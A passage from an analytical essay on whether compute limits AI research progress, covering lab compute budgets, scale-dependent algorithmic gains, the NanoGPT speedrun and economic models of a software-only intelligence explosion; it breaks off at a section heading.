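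At Princeton, 34 percent of jobs ran until the time limit their users had requested. This does not by itself confirm Parkinson's law, because the scheduler stops a job at its limit whether or not it has finished. Sheinberg and colleagues think many users had underestimated how long their jobs would take. Others let their jobs run to the limit on purpose, for example because they had saved their progress and could continue later. Many of these jobs may not have involved deep learning, since chemistry and chemical and biological engineering together used 61 percent of the cluster's reserved GPU time, compared with 5 percent for computer science.

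### How AI companies divide their compute budgets

The public logs contain little information about the largest AI companies, so most evidence about them comes from their spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much of three companies' research and development compute budgets went to final training runs. Two of them, the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

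| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The remaining 77 to 90 percent is research compute. The companies used it to run experiments of various sizes, generate training data, and train models they never released. Nobody outside the companies knows how much went to experiments alone. Economists' models of AI research depend partly on this split.

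For the two Chinese companies, Denain and Wu took total spending from the filings and estimated the cost of each released model from its training compute:

cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour.

The 3,600 converts seconds to hours. Denain and Wu assumed a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for most models, a utilisation of 15 to 35 percent for pretraining and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. At 25 percent and $2, a model that needed 10²⁴ FLOP would cost about $2.2 million. The cost would be $1.2 million at 35 percent and $1.50, or $5.6 million at 15 percent and $3. They ran the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn at random to estimate how far off the total might be.

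MiniMax's share is the least certain, because the company did not disclose enough about Hailuo 02, its video model. Denain and Wu estimate that training it cost between $5 million and $51 million. Their median estimate, $18 million, is about 40 percent of what they think MiniMax spent on all its final runs. Without the Hailuo models, the company's share falls to 12.2 percent, with a 90 percent interval of 6.4 to 23.5 percent. That is probably too low, since the research spending in the calculation still includes whatever MiniMax spent on developing Hailuo. Z.ai's share may be too high, because its reported spending includes rented compute but not the hardware it owns.

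The OpenAI estimate depends on figures that the company showed investors in September 2024 and that journalists later reported. The figures, which included a projection for the last quarter, listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which gives $2 billion for research and $5 billion in total. If OpenAI spread the cost over four years, the total would be $7 billion and final runs would account for about 7 percent of it.

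GPT-4.5 probably made up most of OpenAI's final-run spending. Epoch AI estimated that its training used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 GPUs for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. Values near the middle of these ranges give a cost of about $390 million. Even the highest values give $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the $5 billion. The exact percentage is uncertain, but final runs are unlikely to have taken most of the budget.

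Spending can understate the final runs' share of arithmetic, because failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs often make experiments use chips less efficiently. If OpenAI's final runs got twice as much arithmetic from each dollar as its other work, their 9.6 percent of the spending would correspond to about 17.5 percent of the FLOP.

The budgets are also limited as evidence of full use, because they show that a company wanted the compute but not that its researchers used all of it. OpenAI rented nearly all its compute in 2024, and a company that reserves chips from a cloud provider usually pays for them even when they are idle.

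### GPT-5 and the growth of research budgets

A lab can spend more on compute overall without making its final training run larger. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, which it had released earlier the same year. Yet OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

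Epoch AI attributes this to a change in training methods. Developers had typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, the later stage in which they adapt the model to tasks. From about September 2024, new methods for training models to reason made post-training much more effective. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these methods could cut the pretraining compute needed for a given performance tenfold. In its example, a developer who would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could get the same performance by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same amount as before on post-training.

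OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI decided against this because it would have needed more experiments than the company had compute or time for, and more training data of the right kind. OpenAI was also under pressure from competitors to release a model soon. If this account is right, OpenAI's researchers were short of compute even though the final run shrank, which fits the full-use claim. But the account is an outside inference, and OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model.

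The comparison also shows that compute for research can grow while compute for final training runs falls, so released models alone are not enough to tell whether OpenAI used more compute for development in 2025. Epoch AI expected the fall in training compute to be temporary and predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more than GPT-4.5.

More recent figures suggest that some of the extra hardware goes to inference, which means running finished models for users. In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew 17-fold, from the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to 1.74 million at the end of 2025. About three-quarters of its reported compute spending went to research and development in 2024, but in 2025 the spending was split roughly evenly between research and development and inference.

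OpenAI's research and development capacity probably still grew about threefold in 2025, if its capacity at the end of each year was divided in the same proportions as its spending. But customers used more of the new chips than researchers did. The company as a whole could still have been using all its compute, but this weakens the assumption that new hardware automatically goes into experiments. For 2026, OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute, roughly three times its 2025 budget, and it is not yet known how that will be split between research and inference.

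SpaceX, whose AI division is one of the five developers Epoch AI tracks, is a clearer exception. It has expanded its data centres rapidly but now rents some of the capacity to other companies, including Anthropic and Google. The chips may be fully occupied, but SpaceX's own researchers do not use all of the company's compute. A laboratory that can rent out spare capacity has to weigh each experiment against the rent it could earn from the same chips.

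## Whether small experiments could replace large ones

A laboratory could run a thousand small experiments with the compute of one large one. Whether it should depends on how often a method that improves a small model also improves a large one. If it nearly always does, researchers who enlarge their experiments with each generation of chips do so mostly out of habit, but if it often doesn't, they need larger experiments to find out which methods improve the largest models.

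### Methods whose benefit grows with scale

Researchers often measure a new method by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method would need to match it. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues analysed hundreds of language models and estimated a total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They cautioned that recent methods might help little or not at all in much smaller models.

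Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace that gain to particular methods in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They changed one component at a time in a Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same error. Rotary position embedding reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.44, SwiGLU by 1.17, and AdamW by 1.67 compared with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), an older rule for adjusting parameters. The largest reduction, a factor of 1.87, came from rescaling signals before each layer's main step instead of after it.

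These gains overlapped. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four of the changes made since 2017 together, the model needed 1.33 times as much compute, whereas multiplying the separate gains predicts 3.55 times. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than in a Model T. The modern small Transformer was only 7.9 times as efficient as a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a common design for language models before the Transformer.

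They then trained Transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a scaling law to each design. A scaling law is a formula that gives a model's error as a function of compute, model size or data. Theirs was

error − 1.9 = *A* × *C*^(−*α*),

where *C* is compute and 1.9 is their estimate of the error that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent *α* was 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for a version with the older components and 0.067 for the LSTM. To halve the avoidable error, a developer needs 2^(1/*α*) times as much compute, which is about 1,700 times for the modern Transformer and 31,000 times for the LSTM. Each halving therefore multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 18. The older components barely changed the exponent, so the gain from replacing them stayed about the same at every size.

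The other change whose benefit grew with scale was in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more text. Under a rule that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, a developer with ten times the compute makes the model 5.4 times as large and uses 1.9 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that both should grow by about the same factor, a rule now called Chinchilla scaling. Gundlach and colleagues' formula gives almost no gain from switching to the newer rule at 10¹⁹ FLOP and a gain of about 1.2-fold at 10²⁰.

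The table shows their estimates for a model trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical budget for notable models in 2023.

| Change | Gain | Share of total (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the Transformer, with the 2020 rule | 352× | 72% |
| From the 2020 rule to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7× | 16% |
| Changes with the same gain at every scale | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The 2.6 figure includes a twofold gain for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network on each token. That gain comes from other papers. An earlier version of the study extrapolated to 2 × 10²³ FLOP. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, attributed 91 percent of the gains to the two scale-dependent changes in its summary of that version, and less than 10 percent to the scale-independent changes it had tested.

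At 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the methods together give only about a 20-fold gain. A researcher who could train only models that small would have seen that the Transformer was better, but not that it would become hundreds of times better with more compute. A method that improves with compute at a similar rate but starts out weaker might even perform worse than the old one in a small test.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

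The experiments covered budgets of around 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the estimates for 2023 extrapolate by a factor of about 100,000, and small inaccuracies in the exponents can change them greatly. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the Transformer's and the LSTM's exponents by 25 percent either way, keeping the errors at 10¹⁶ FLOP as measured, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain. The conclusion that a few methods matter most is therefore much firmer than the figure of 3,360.

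The comparisons also depend on how well the researchers tuned each model. SGD long looked much worse than newer optimizers for training Transformers, until other researchers found settings that nearly closed the gap. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers but have published very little on scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate of each design in the same way, but they acknowledge that a more thorough search at every size might improve the LSTM or even change the slope of its scaling curve. Some of the Transformer's measured advantage could come from the extra work on scaling it.

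They may also have underestimated scale dependence elsewhere. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two papers in which the gain from mixture-of-experts models rises with compute. One estimates a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at only 10²⁰. The estimates differ widely, but both are well above the twofold gain in the table. Forethought also suspects that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks depends on scale, because a model has to succeed at a task occasionally before training can reinforce its successes. Nobody has measured the gain from reinforcement learning across scales in the same way.

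Other methods may help small models more than large ones. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, combining model designs and text collections published from 2019 to 2025. Better text gave a 12-fold gain on a set of easy benchmarks, and better designs gave a 3.7-fold gain. But Patel and Han expect careful filtering of text to matter less in large models, which have more capacity to absorb poor text along with the good. Forethought cites a paper for the stronger claim that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all.

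Patel and Han also argue that a small test misses the main value of many design changes. As models and clusters grow, training can become unstable or run out of memory, and much research on model design removes such obstacles. A small test may not run into these obstacles, and a model that would have trained smoothly without the changes gains little from them.

### The compute-dependent study

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, tested the same idea more directly. They call a method compute-independent if it helps about equally at every scale, and compute-dependent if it helps large models but does little for small ones or harms them. They trained scaled-down versions of GPT-2 for 50,000 steps and compared how quickly each version reached a given error.

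| Method | What it does | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Rescales signals in the network | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary position embedding | Encodes word order | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| FlashAttention | Computes attention faster | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| All three together | | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention | Saves memory by sharing parts of attention | 0.67× | 0.93× |
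| Sparse attention | Relates each token to only some earlier ones | 0.52× | 0.96× |

They classify the first three methods as compute-independent and the last two as compute-dependent. FlashAttention's gain is close to 1 because it saves time without reducing the number of operations. It cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320.

Multi-query and sparse attention made the small model worse and barely harmed the larger one, as the theory predicts. But the experiment stopped before either method became useful, and two model sizes are little evidence of a trend. Some of the figures are also inconsistent. At 110 million parameters, both methods reached a lower error than the unmodified model, which by the paper's definition should mean a gain of at least 1.

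The combined gain from the compute-independent methods also fell from 3.48-fold to 1.80-fold when the model roughly doubled in size. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a summary one of the team wrote for Epoch AI's newsletter, gives the combined gain as about 3.5-fold and the size of the test model as about 165 million parameters. In the paper, the 3.5-fold gain applies only to the 50-million-parameter model. A laboratory that tested only at that size would have overestimated the gain for the larger model.

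The evidence for large benefits at scale comes from older papers. Sanderson and colleagues estimate from published results that the gain was 20-fold to 50-fold for the Transformer and 7-fold to 11-fold for mixture-of-experts models. The 11-fold figure comes from comparing DeepSeek-V3 with Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek's final training run took 2.788 million GPU-hours, while Meta used 30.84 million on more powerful chips for a model that performed about as well or worse. DeepSeek combined mixture of experts with several other new methods, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one of them.

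Josephson takes DeepSeek-V3 as evidence that better methods can make up for limited hardware, but notes that DeepSeek's most important methods work best at scale. DeepSeek had far less hardware than Meta but still had enough to train a model with 671 billion parameters. Its success is weak evidence of what researchers could have achieved with models a thousand times smaller.

Tom Davidson, who has written on how AI could speed up its own development, objects that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. He points out that progress in methods hasn't slowed, although fewer runs worldwide are now close to the size of the largest models. Josephson replies that the leading laboratories' "small" experiments may use dozens or hundreds of H100 chips, far more compute than large experiments used a few years ago. If so, laboratories don't need full-size tests, but the tests they do need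 have grown. This is a weaker version of the constant-count claim, because a laboratory can run many such tests with the compute used for one final training run.

### Predicting large runs from small ones

Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight V100s, GPUs released in 2017. This was enough to detect that the advantage of the past decade's most important scale-dependent method grows with scale, because they trained each design at many sizes and compared slopes. A researcher who tests a new idea at one size learns only which method is better at that size, and may conclude too quickly that a larger experiment is necessary.

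Settings can be extrapolated in a similar way. The best learning rate changes with model size, and searching for it in a very large model would be extremely expensive. For each design, Gundlach and colleagues therefore tried eight learning rates at each of 11 small sizes, using only 5 percent of the text a full run would need. They fitted a curve to the results at each size to find the best rate, and then fitted a power law,

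best learning rate = *A* × *N*^*k*,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *A* and *k* are constants for that design. The formula gave them a learning rate for every model in the main experiment without another search. Patel and Han used a similar method, searching at five combinations of model size and amount of text. Neither team needed to extrapolate its learning rates to models anywhere near the size of the largest ones, where an error would cost much more.

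The 2020 rule for dividing compute shows the risk of such extrapolation. Later researchers traced its errors to the use of small models, parameters that Kaplan and colleagues left out of their count, and a warm-up period at the start of training that was the same length for every model. The old and new rules perform almost equally well within the range Kaplan and colleagues tested, so more runs of the same size would have done little to expose the mistake. Hoffmann and colleagues corrected it with a new study. Developers who followed the old rule until then would have wasted more compute the larger their budgets were.

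Small runs can also give misleading comparisons between individual methods, as in the dataset tests described earlier. They are useful for discarding most ideas, but a developer about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a final run has good reason to test the remaining ideas at a larger scale.

### The modded-nanogpt speedrun

Competitors in a speedrun try to reach a fixed result in as little time as possible, so a better method or faster software shortens the experiment instead of enlarging it. The best-known example in language modelling is modded-nanogpt, also called the NanoGPT speedrun. Competitors use eight H100 GPUs to train a 124-million-parameter model, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, until its error on a standard collection of web text falls to 3.28.

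Andrej Karpathy's original program took 45 minutes in May 2024. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record had fallen to about three minutes by January 2025, stayed there until July, and dropped to 2 minutes 20 seconds over the next three months. It reached 85.56 seconds in March 2026. Wang (2026) reported in June that the company Recursive had cut it from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds, which is about 35 times faster than the original program.

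Hans Gundlach, in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, estimated that nearly all of the speedrun's improvement came from doing fewer operations. Better use of the hardware contributed a factor of only about 1.1, partly because the original program was already efficient. The speedrun therefore mostly measures progress in methods, which its competitors made with runs costing a few dollars or less.

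METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, classified the first 77 records, which together made training 31 times faster, by the source of their ideas. Ideas that competitors took directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, ideas they adapted made it 3.0 times faster, and ideas they invented made it 1.6 times faster. Other researchers may have needed larger experiments to develop the borrowed methods, so the 31-fold gain may overstate what small experiments can discover.

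The speedrun's clearest invention is Muon, a rule for adjusting a model's parameters. A competitor introduced it in the third record, and developers later used it in Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models. No larger version of the speedrun exists to show what share of its other inventions carried over to large models. METR warns that what matters in a model of 124 million parameters may differ from what matters above 100 billion.

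Many of the gains do hold at intermediate sizes. Gundlach reports that they look similar at 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, though slightly larger in the small model. The speedrun also has a track for a 350-million-parameter model, where most of the improvement came from reusing methods from the smaller model. Karpathy used many of the speedrun's methods in nanochat, his program for training a small chatbot. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), he said nanochat could beat the score of the full-size GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, after about three hours on eight H100s, for $73. OpenAI's 2019 training run took a week and cost about $43,000. Cheaper hardware and better text also contributed to the saving.

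Some tricks work only at one size, such as a learning-rate adjustment that suits a particular model. Keller Jordan, who founded the speedrun, has said that some of the competition's methods probably won't scale. Gundlach found no speedrun method whose benefit clearly grows with scale as the Transformer's did. This may be because competitors keep only changes that help immediately at 124 million parameters, which rules out any method that starts to help at 10 billion.

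Small runs also make it possible to do a very large number of tests. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how two AI agents made about 10,000 runs in two weeks on chips that would otherwise have been idle. They were competing on a track that counts training steps and allows changes only to the optimiser and related settings. The runs used about 14,000 GPU-hours, or 1.4 each, and cut the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930, an improvement of only 2 percent. The agents made full use of the hardware without running larger experiments.

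Such small improvements are hard to tell from chance. In July, METR (2026) reported on agents that started from the 85.56-second record. Two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, appeared to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR reran their final programs. The newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements. Experiments accounted for 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most attempts, probably because the agents had constant access to 32 GPUs and used them inefficiently. METR estimated that human competitors need about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,400, to make a 1 percent improvement.

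METR also notes that checking a pretraining method on a frontier model may require millions of dollars of compute. Testing whether a change makes a finished model run faster is often cheaper. How much experiments need to grow therefore depends on what a laboratory studies. The speedrun suggests that researchers can develop many ordinary pretraining improvements with small models, and about half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue took no more compute than training GPT-2. Researchers most need large experiments to test methods that change the slope of a model's scaling curve or keep large runs stable, and to confirm that a combination of small gains still works.

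### What the compute of one full-size run buys

Suppose a full-size run uses 10²⁵ FLOP and a laboratory sets aside the same amount for testing ideas. If results carry over from runs at 1/1,000 of full scale, each test uses 10²² FLOP and the laboratory can test 1,000 ideas. If tests must be at least 1/10 of full scale to be reliable, each uses 10²⁴ FLOP and the laboratory can test only 10. If one idea in 50 is useful, the laboratory can expect to find 20 useful ideas in the first case and 0.2 in the second, which is one for every five such budgets.

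The laboratory can do better by screening ideas with cheap tests and repeating only the successes at 1/10 scale. Suppose the cheap test is right 80 percent of the time, whether or not an idea is useful. Of every 1,000 ideas, 20 are useful and 16 of those pass, along with 196 of the 980 useless ones. The laboratory then has 212 ideas to check at the larger size. For *n* ideas, the compute used, as a share of the budget, is

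*n*/1,000 + 0.212*n*/10 = 0.0222*n*.

Setting this equal to 1 gives *n* ≈ 45.

| Plan | Tests at 1/1,000 scale | Tests at 1/10 scale | Useful ideas found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small tests are fully reliable | 1,000 | 0 | 20 |
| Only large tests, no screening | 0 | 10 | 0.2 |
| Screening that is right 80% of the time | 45 | 9.5 | 0.7 |
| Screening that is right 95% of the time | 128 | 8.7 | 2.4 |

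Screening that is 80 percent accurate makes the laboratory 3.6 times as productive as large tests alone would. Most of its experiments are small, but the large ones use about 95 percent of the compute, mainly to reject ideas that passed the small tests by chance. The researchers would find fewer useful ideas without the large experiments, though someone who saw only the compute totals might think they ran them out of habit.

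The example treats the small test's errors as random. A method that helps large models but harms small ones would fail the test however often the laboratory repeated it. To find such methods, the researchers would need to compare how quickly results improve across several model sizes, or try some ideas at 1/10 scale despite poor early results.

Whether more hardware allows more tests depends on whether the smallest reliable test grows too. Suppose full-size runs and the testing budget both become ten times larger. If a reliable test still has to be 1/10 of full scale, the budget still covers 10 tests, matching the constant-count claim. If tests of 10²⁴ FLOP remain reliable, it covers 100.

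## How experiment size enters models of research output

Economists have modeled what would happen if AI systems took over research while the supply of chips stayed the same. Their equations include the claim that the number of experiments stays constant as compute grows, and their answers depend heavily on whether they count compute or experiments.

### Researchers and compute as inputs

A production function is a formula that calculates output from inputs. Here the inputs are compute and researchers' work, and the output is research effort, which drives improvements in methods. Most of these models assume a constant elasticity of substitution, written *σ*, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If compute becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to wages, a laboratory that minimises its costs will use about *σ* percent more compute per researcher.

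With *K* for compute, *L* for researchers' work and *γ* for the weight on compute, research effort is

*F* = [*γK*^*ρ* + (1 − *γ*)*L*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*.

When *σ* is 1, the formula becomes *K*^*γ* × *L*^(1−*γ*). Above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and a laboratory can make up for scarce compute by adding researchers. Below 1, they are complements, and research effort has a ceiling if compute is fixed, as the serial hour limits the speedup in Amdahl's formula. The table shows research effort when a laboratory adds researchers but no compute, with both inputs starting at 1 and *γ* = 1/2.

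| Elasticity | 10 times the researchers | 100 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 5 |
| 5/6 (0.83) | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | no limit |

### Counting compute or counting experiments

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put this function into a model of how a laboratory's methods improve:

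rate of improvement = *θ* × *A*^*φ* × *F*^*λ*.

*A* is the quality of the laboratory's algorithms and *θ* is a constant. If *φ* is below 1, proportional improvements get harder to find as algorithms get better. The exponent *λ*, which is at most 1, allows for researchers getting in one another's way.

In the raw-compute version of the model, *K* is simply research compute. Whitfill and Wu worried that this ignores the size of the largest models, since a laboratory with larger models may need larger experiments. In their frontier-experiments version, they therefore replaced *K* with the number of near-frontier experiments the laboratory can run:

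*E* = *x* × research compute / training compute.

Here *x* measures how well small experiments predict large ones. It is 1 if only full-size runs are informative and 1,000 if runs at a thousandth of full scale are good enough.

Suppose a laboratory uses 10²⁵ FLOP for training and 3 × 10²⁵ for research, and *x* is 100. It can run 100 × 3 = 300 near-frontier experiments. If both amounts grow fourfold, their ratio is still 3, so the laboratory can still run 300. The compute input to research has then quadrupled in the raw-compute version but hasn't changed in the frontier-experiments version. If only research compute had quadrupled, the laboratory could run 1,200 experiments.

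In this model, the number of experiments therefore stays constant if neither *x* nor the ratio of research to training compute changes. Better algorithms don't raise that number, because they make the experiments and the full-size run more efficient by the same factor.

### When AI systems replace researchers

Whitfill and Wu wanted to know whether AI could cause a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI methods faster and faster without any new hardware. They assumed that an AI system can fully replace a human researcher. As algorithms improve, the laboratory can run more copies of the system on the same chips, so *L* grows with *A* while research compute stays fixed. Whether progress then becomes explosive depends on the elasticity:

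| Elasticity | Condition for explosive progress |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | *φ* > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | *φ* + (1 − *γ*)*λ* > 1 |
| Above 1 | *φ* + *λ* > 1 |

With an elasticity below 1, research effort approaches its ceiling and further copies hardly help. Progress could still explode if *φ* were above 1, but then a fixed team of human researchers could also cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible. With an elasticity above 1, they think an explosion is at least possible, although the evidence on *φ* and *λ* is mixed.

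Compute can also prevent an explosion without imposing a ceiling. When the elasticity is 1, an explosion requires (1 − *γ*) × *λ*/(1 − *φ*) to exceed 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for *λ*/(1 − *φ*) in three areas of AI, with wide uncertainty. If compute's weight, *γ*, is two-thirds, the product is only 0.4 to 0.6. Adding AI researchers would still speed up research, but each round of improvements would lead to a smaller one.

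### The estimates

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from how laboratories changed their mix of compute and staff as prices changed. Their data consist of 27 observations, each for one company in one year, covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

The staff numbers include people who do no research. Wages come from companies' financial statements where available, and otherwise from sources such as job advertisements and salary websites. Compute prices are rental rates for the GPUs each company was probably using, adjusted for GPU speed.

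For the raw-compute version, the equation is

ln(research compute / staff) = constant + *σ* × ln(wage / compute price).

Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and compute per employee rose by an even larger factor. The estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers is 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. At that value, a tenfold fall in the relative price of compute leads a laboratory to use about 380 times as much compute per employee and spend about 38 times as much on compute per dollar of wages.

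The price of a near-frontier experiment behaved differently. It depends on the size of the largest training runs as well as on the price of compute, and those runs grew faster than compute got cheaper. Experiments therefore became more expensive relative to staff, but laboratories kept paying for them. For this version, the equation has an extra term:

ln(research compute / staff) = constant + *σ* × ln(wage / compute price) + (1 − *σ*) × ln(training compute).

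The estimated elasticity of substitution between researchers and near-frontier experiments is −0.10. The model does not allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would make the two inputs perfect complements, so a laboratory that added a million AI researchers but could not run more near-frontier experiments would make no faster progress.

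The table compares these results with some of Whitfill and Wu's checks. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Data used | Raw compute | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |

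Whitfill and Wu describe their results as qualitatively similar throughout. But when they calculated compute prices differently, their raw-compute estimate of the elasticity of substitution fell below 1, to 0.89, which makes researchers and compute complements. The difference between 0.89 and 1 matters only after a very large increase in researchers. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.89, research effort can grow up to about 300-fold on fixed compute.

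The raw-compute version also leaves out algorithmic progress. If better algorithms let researchers run the same experiment with fewer operations, the effective price of research compute fell faster than GPU rental rates did. Including this would bring the estimate of 2.58 closer to 1, but not below it.

### The assumption about research compute

Whitfill and Wu had almost no data on research compute. The news site The Information had reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year. This assumption makes *E* always equal to *x*/3, so the number of near-frontier experiments is constant in their data regardless of what the laboratories actually did. They acknowledge this in a footnote and warn that the frontier-experiments estimate in particular "could be badly wrong".

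The algebra shows how much depends on the assumption. If research compute is a third of training compute, the left side of the equation is

ln(training compute) − ln(3) − ln(staff).

Training compute is also an explanatory variable, so the regression can match that part of the dependent variable exactly, leaving only staff numbers to explain. The estimate of −0.10 therefore measures how staff numbers varied with relative prices when training compute is held constant. It does not show whether laboratories ran more or fewer experiments.

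This also weakens an argument for the frontier-experiments version. Whitfill and Wu point out that if the raw-compute version were correct, adding training compute to the regression should not change the estimated elasticity, which in fact fell from 2.58 to −0.10. But the research compute figures were training compute divided by three, so adding training compute was likely to change the estimate whichever version was correct.

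By later estimates, final training runs probably took about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024, which makes research compute about nine times training compute instead of a third of it. Part of the gap may come from definitions, since the spending that OpenAI labelled as training probably included many experiments.

A reader of an earlier version found that the method also implied a cost of about $30 million for OpenAI's research compute in 2023 and 2024, although the company spent at least $1 billion on research compute in 2024 alone.

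Neither error would bias the elasticity if it were the same size every year, because a constant factor changes only the constant in the equation. But the estimate would be wrong if the ratio of research to training compute changed as compute became cheaper, and this ratio can change quickly, as OpenAI's probably did with GPT-5. If laboratories ran fewer near-frontier experiments as these became more expensive, they were replacing experiments with people more readily than the estimate implies. If they ran more, the estimate is harder to explain with this model.

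### Whether compute would limit AI researchers

Epoch AI has argued that an acceleration driven by software alone would last only until compute ran short. It had no estimate of the elasticity for AI research, so it pointed to an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. At that value, it argued, the acceleration would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. The first table supports this conclusion, since even unlimited researchers raise research effort only about fivefold.

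Tom Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which calls itself a rough research note. He has several reasons for thinking that fixed elasticities from other industries are misleading:

- The studies behind them usually cover cases in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two. AI could increase the amount of research work by many orders of magnitude.
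- Elasticities tend to be higher over longer periods, because companies reorganise production around whatever is plentiful. AI researchers who think quickly might reorganise their work within days or weeks.
- The studies measure the effect of more workers, whereas AI researchers could also become smarter and faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.
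- Researchers have ways to save compute that a factory lacks, such as running smaller tests, stopping bad runs early and designing better experiments.

Davidson thinks the elasticity is most likely between 5/6 and 1. In that range, limited compute makes little difference at first. With equal weights, 100 times as many researchers raise research effort 6-fold at the low end and 10-fold at the high end, while 100,000 times as many raise it 20-fold and 316-fold. His range is a judgement based on conversations with AI researchers and on which ceilings seem believable to him, so it is no better measured than Epoch AI's figure.

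The growth of AI research since AlexNet in 2012 is further evidence against a low elasticity in the raw-compute version. The compute available for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude, while the number of people doing comparable research has grown by perhaps three. Suppose the elasticity is 0.7. If compute and researchers are equally scarce today, then compute was so scarce in 2012 that doubling the number of researchers would have raised research effort by less than half a percent. If they were equally scarce in 2012 instead, doubling compute today would add less than half a percent, and laboratories would have little reason to buy more. Yet laboratories compete for both chips and researchers. A low elasticity also implies that compute's share of the budget should fall as compute gets cheaper, and that has not happened.

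This argument doesn't work against the frontier-experiments version, because the number of near-frontier experiments has not grown by eight orders of magnitude. Laboratories would have had to spend far more on compute just to keep that number from falling, so their rising budgets fit this version well.

Davidson again answers that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, which corresponds to a rising *x* in the equation. Extrapolation works for many methods, but not for those whose benefit depends on scale.

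He points out that progress hasn't slowed even though fewer runs worldwide are now near the frontier, but the worldwide total may be the wrong thing to count. A laboratory that goes from spending $1 million on a model to $100 million can increase its experiment budget in the same proportion and run as many near-frontier experiments as before. Progress could then continue even if fewer laboratories could take part.

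### Holding the frontier still

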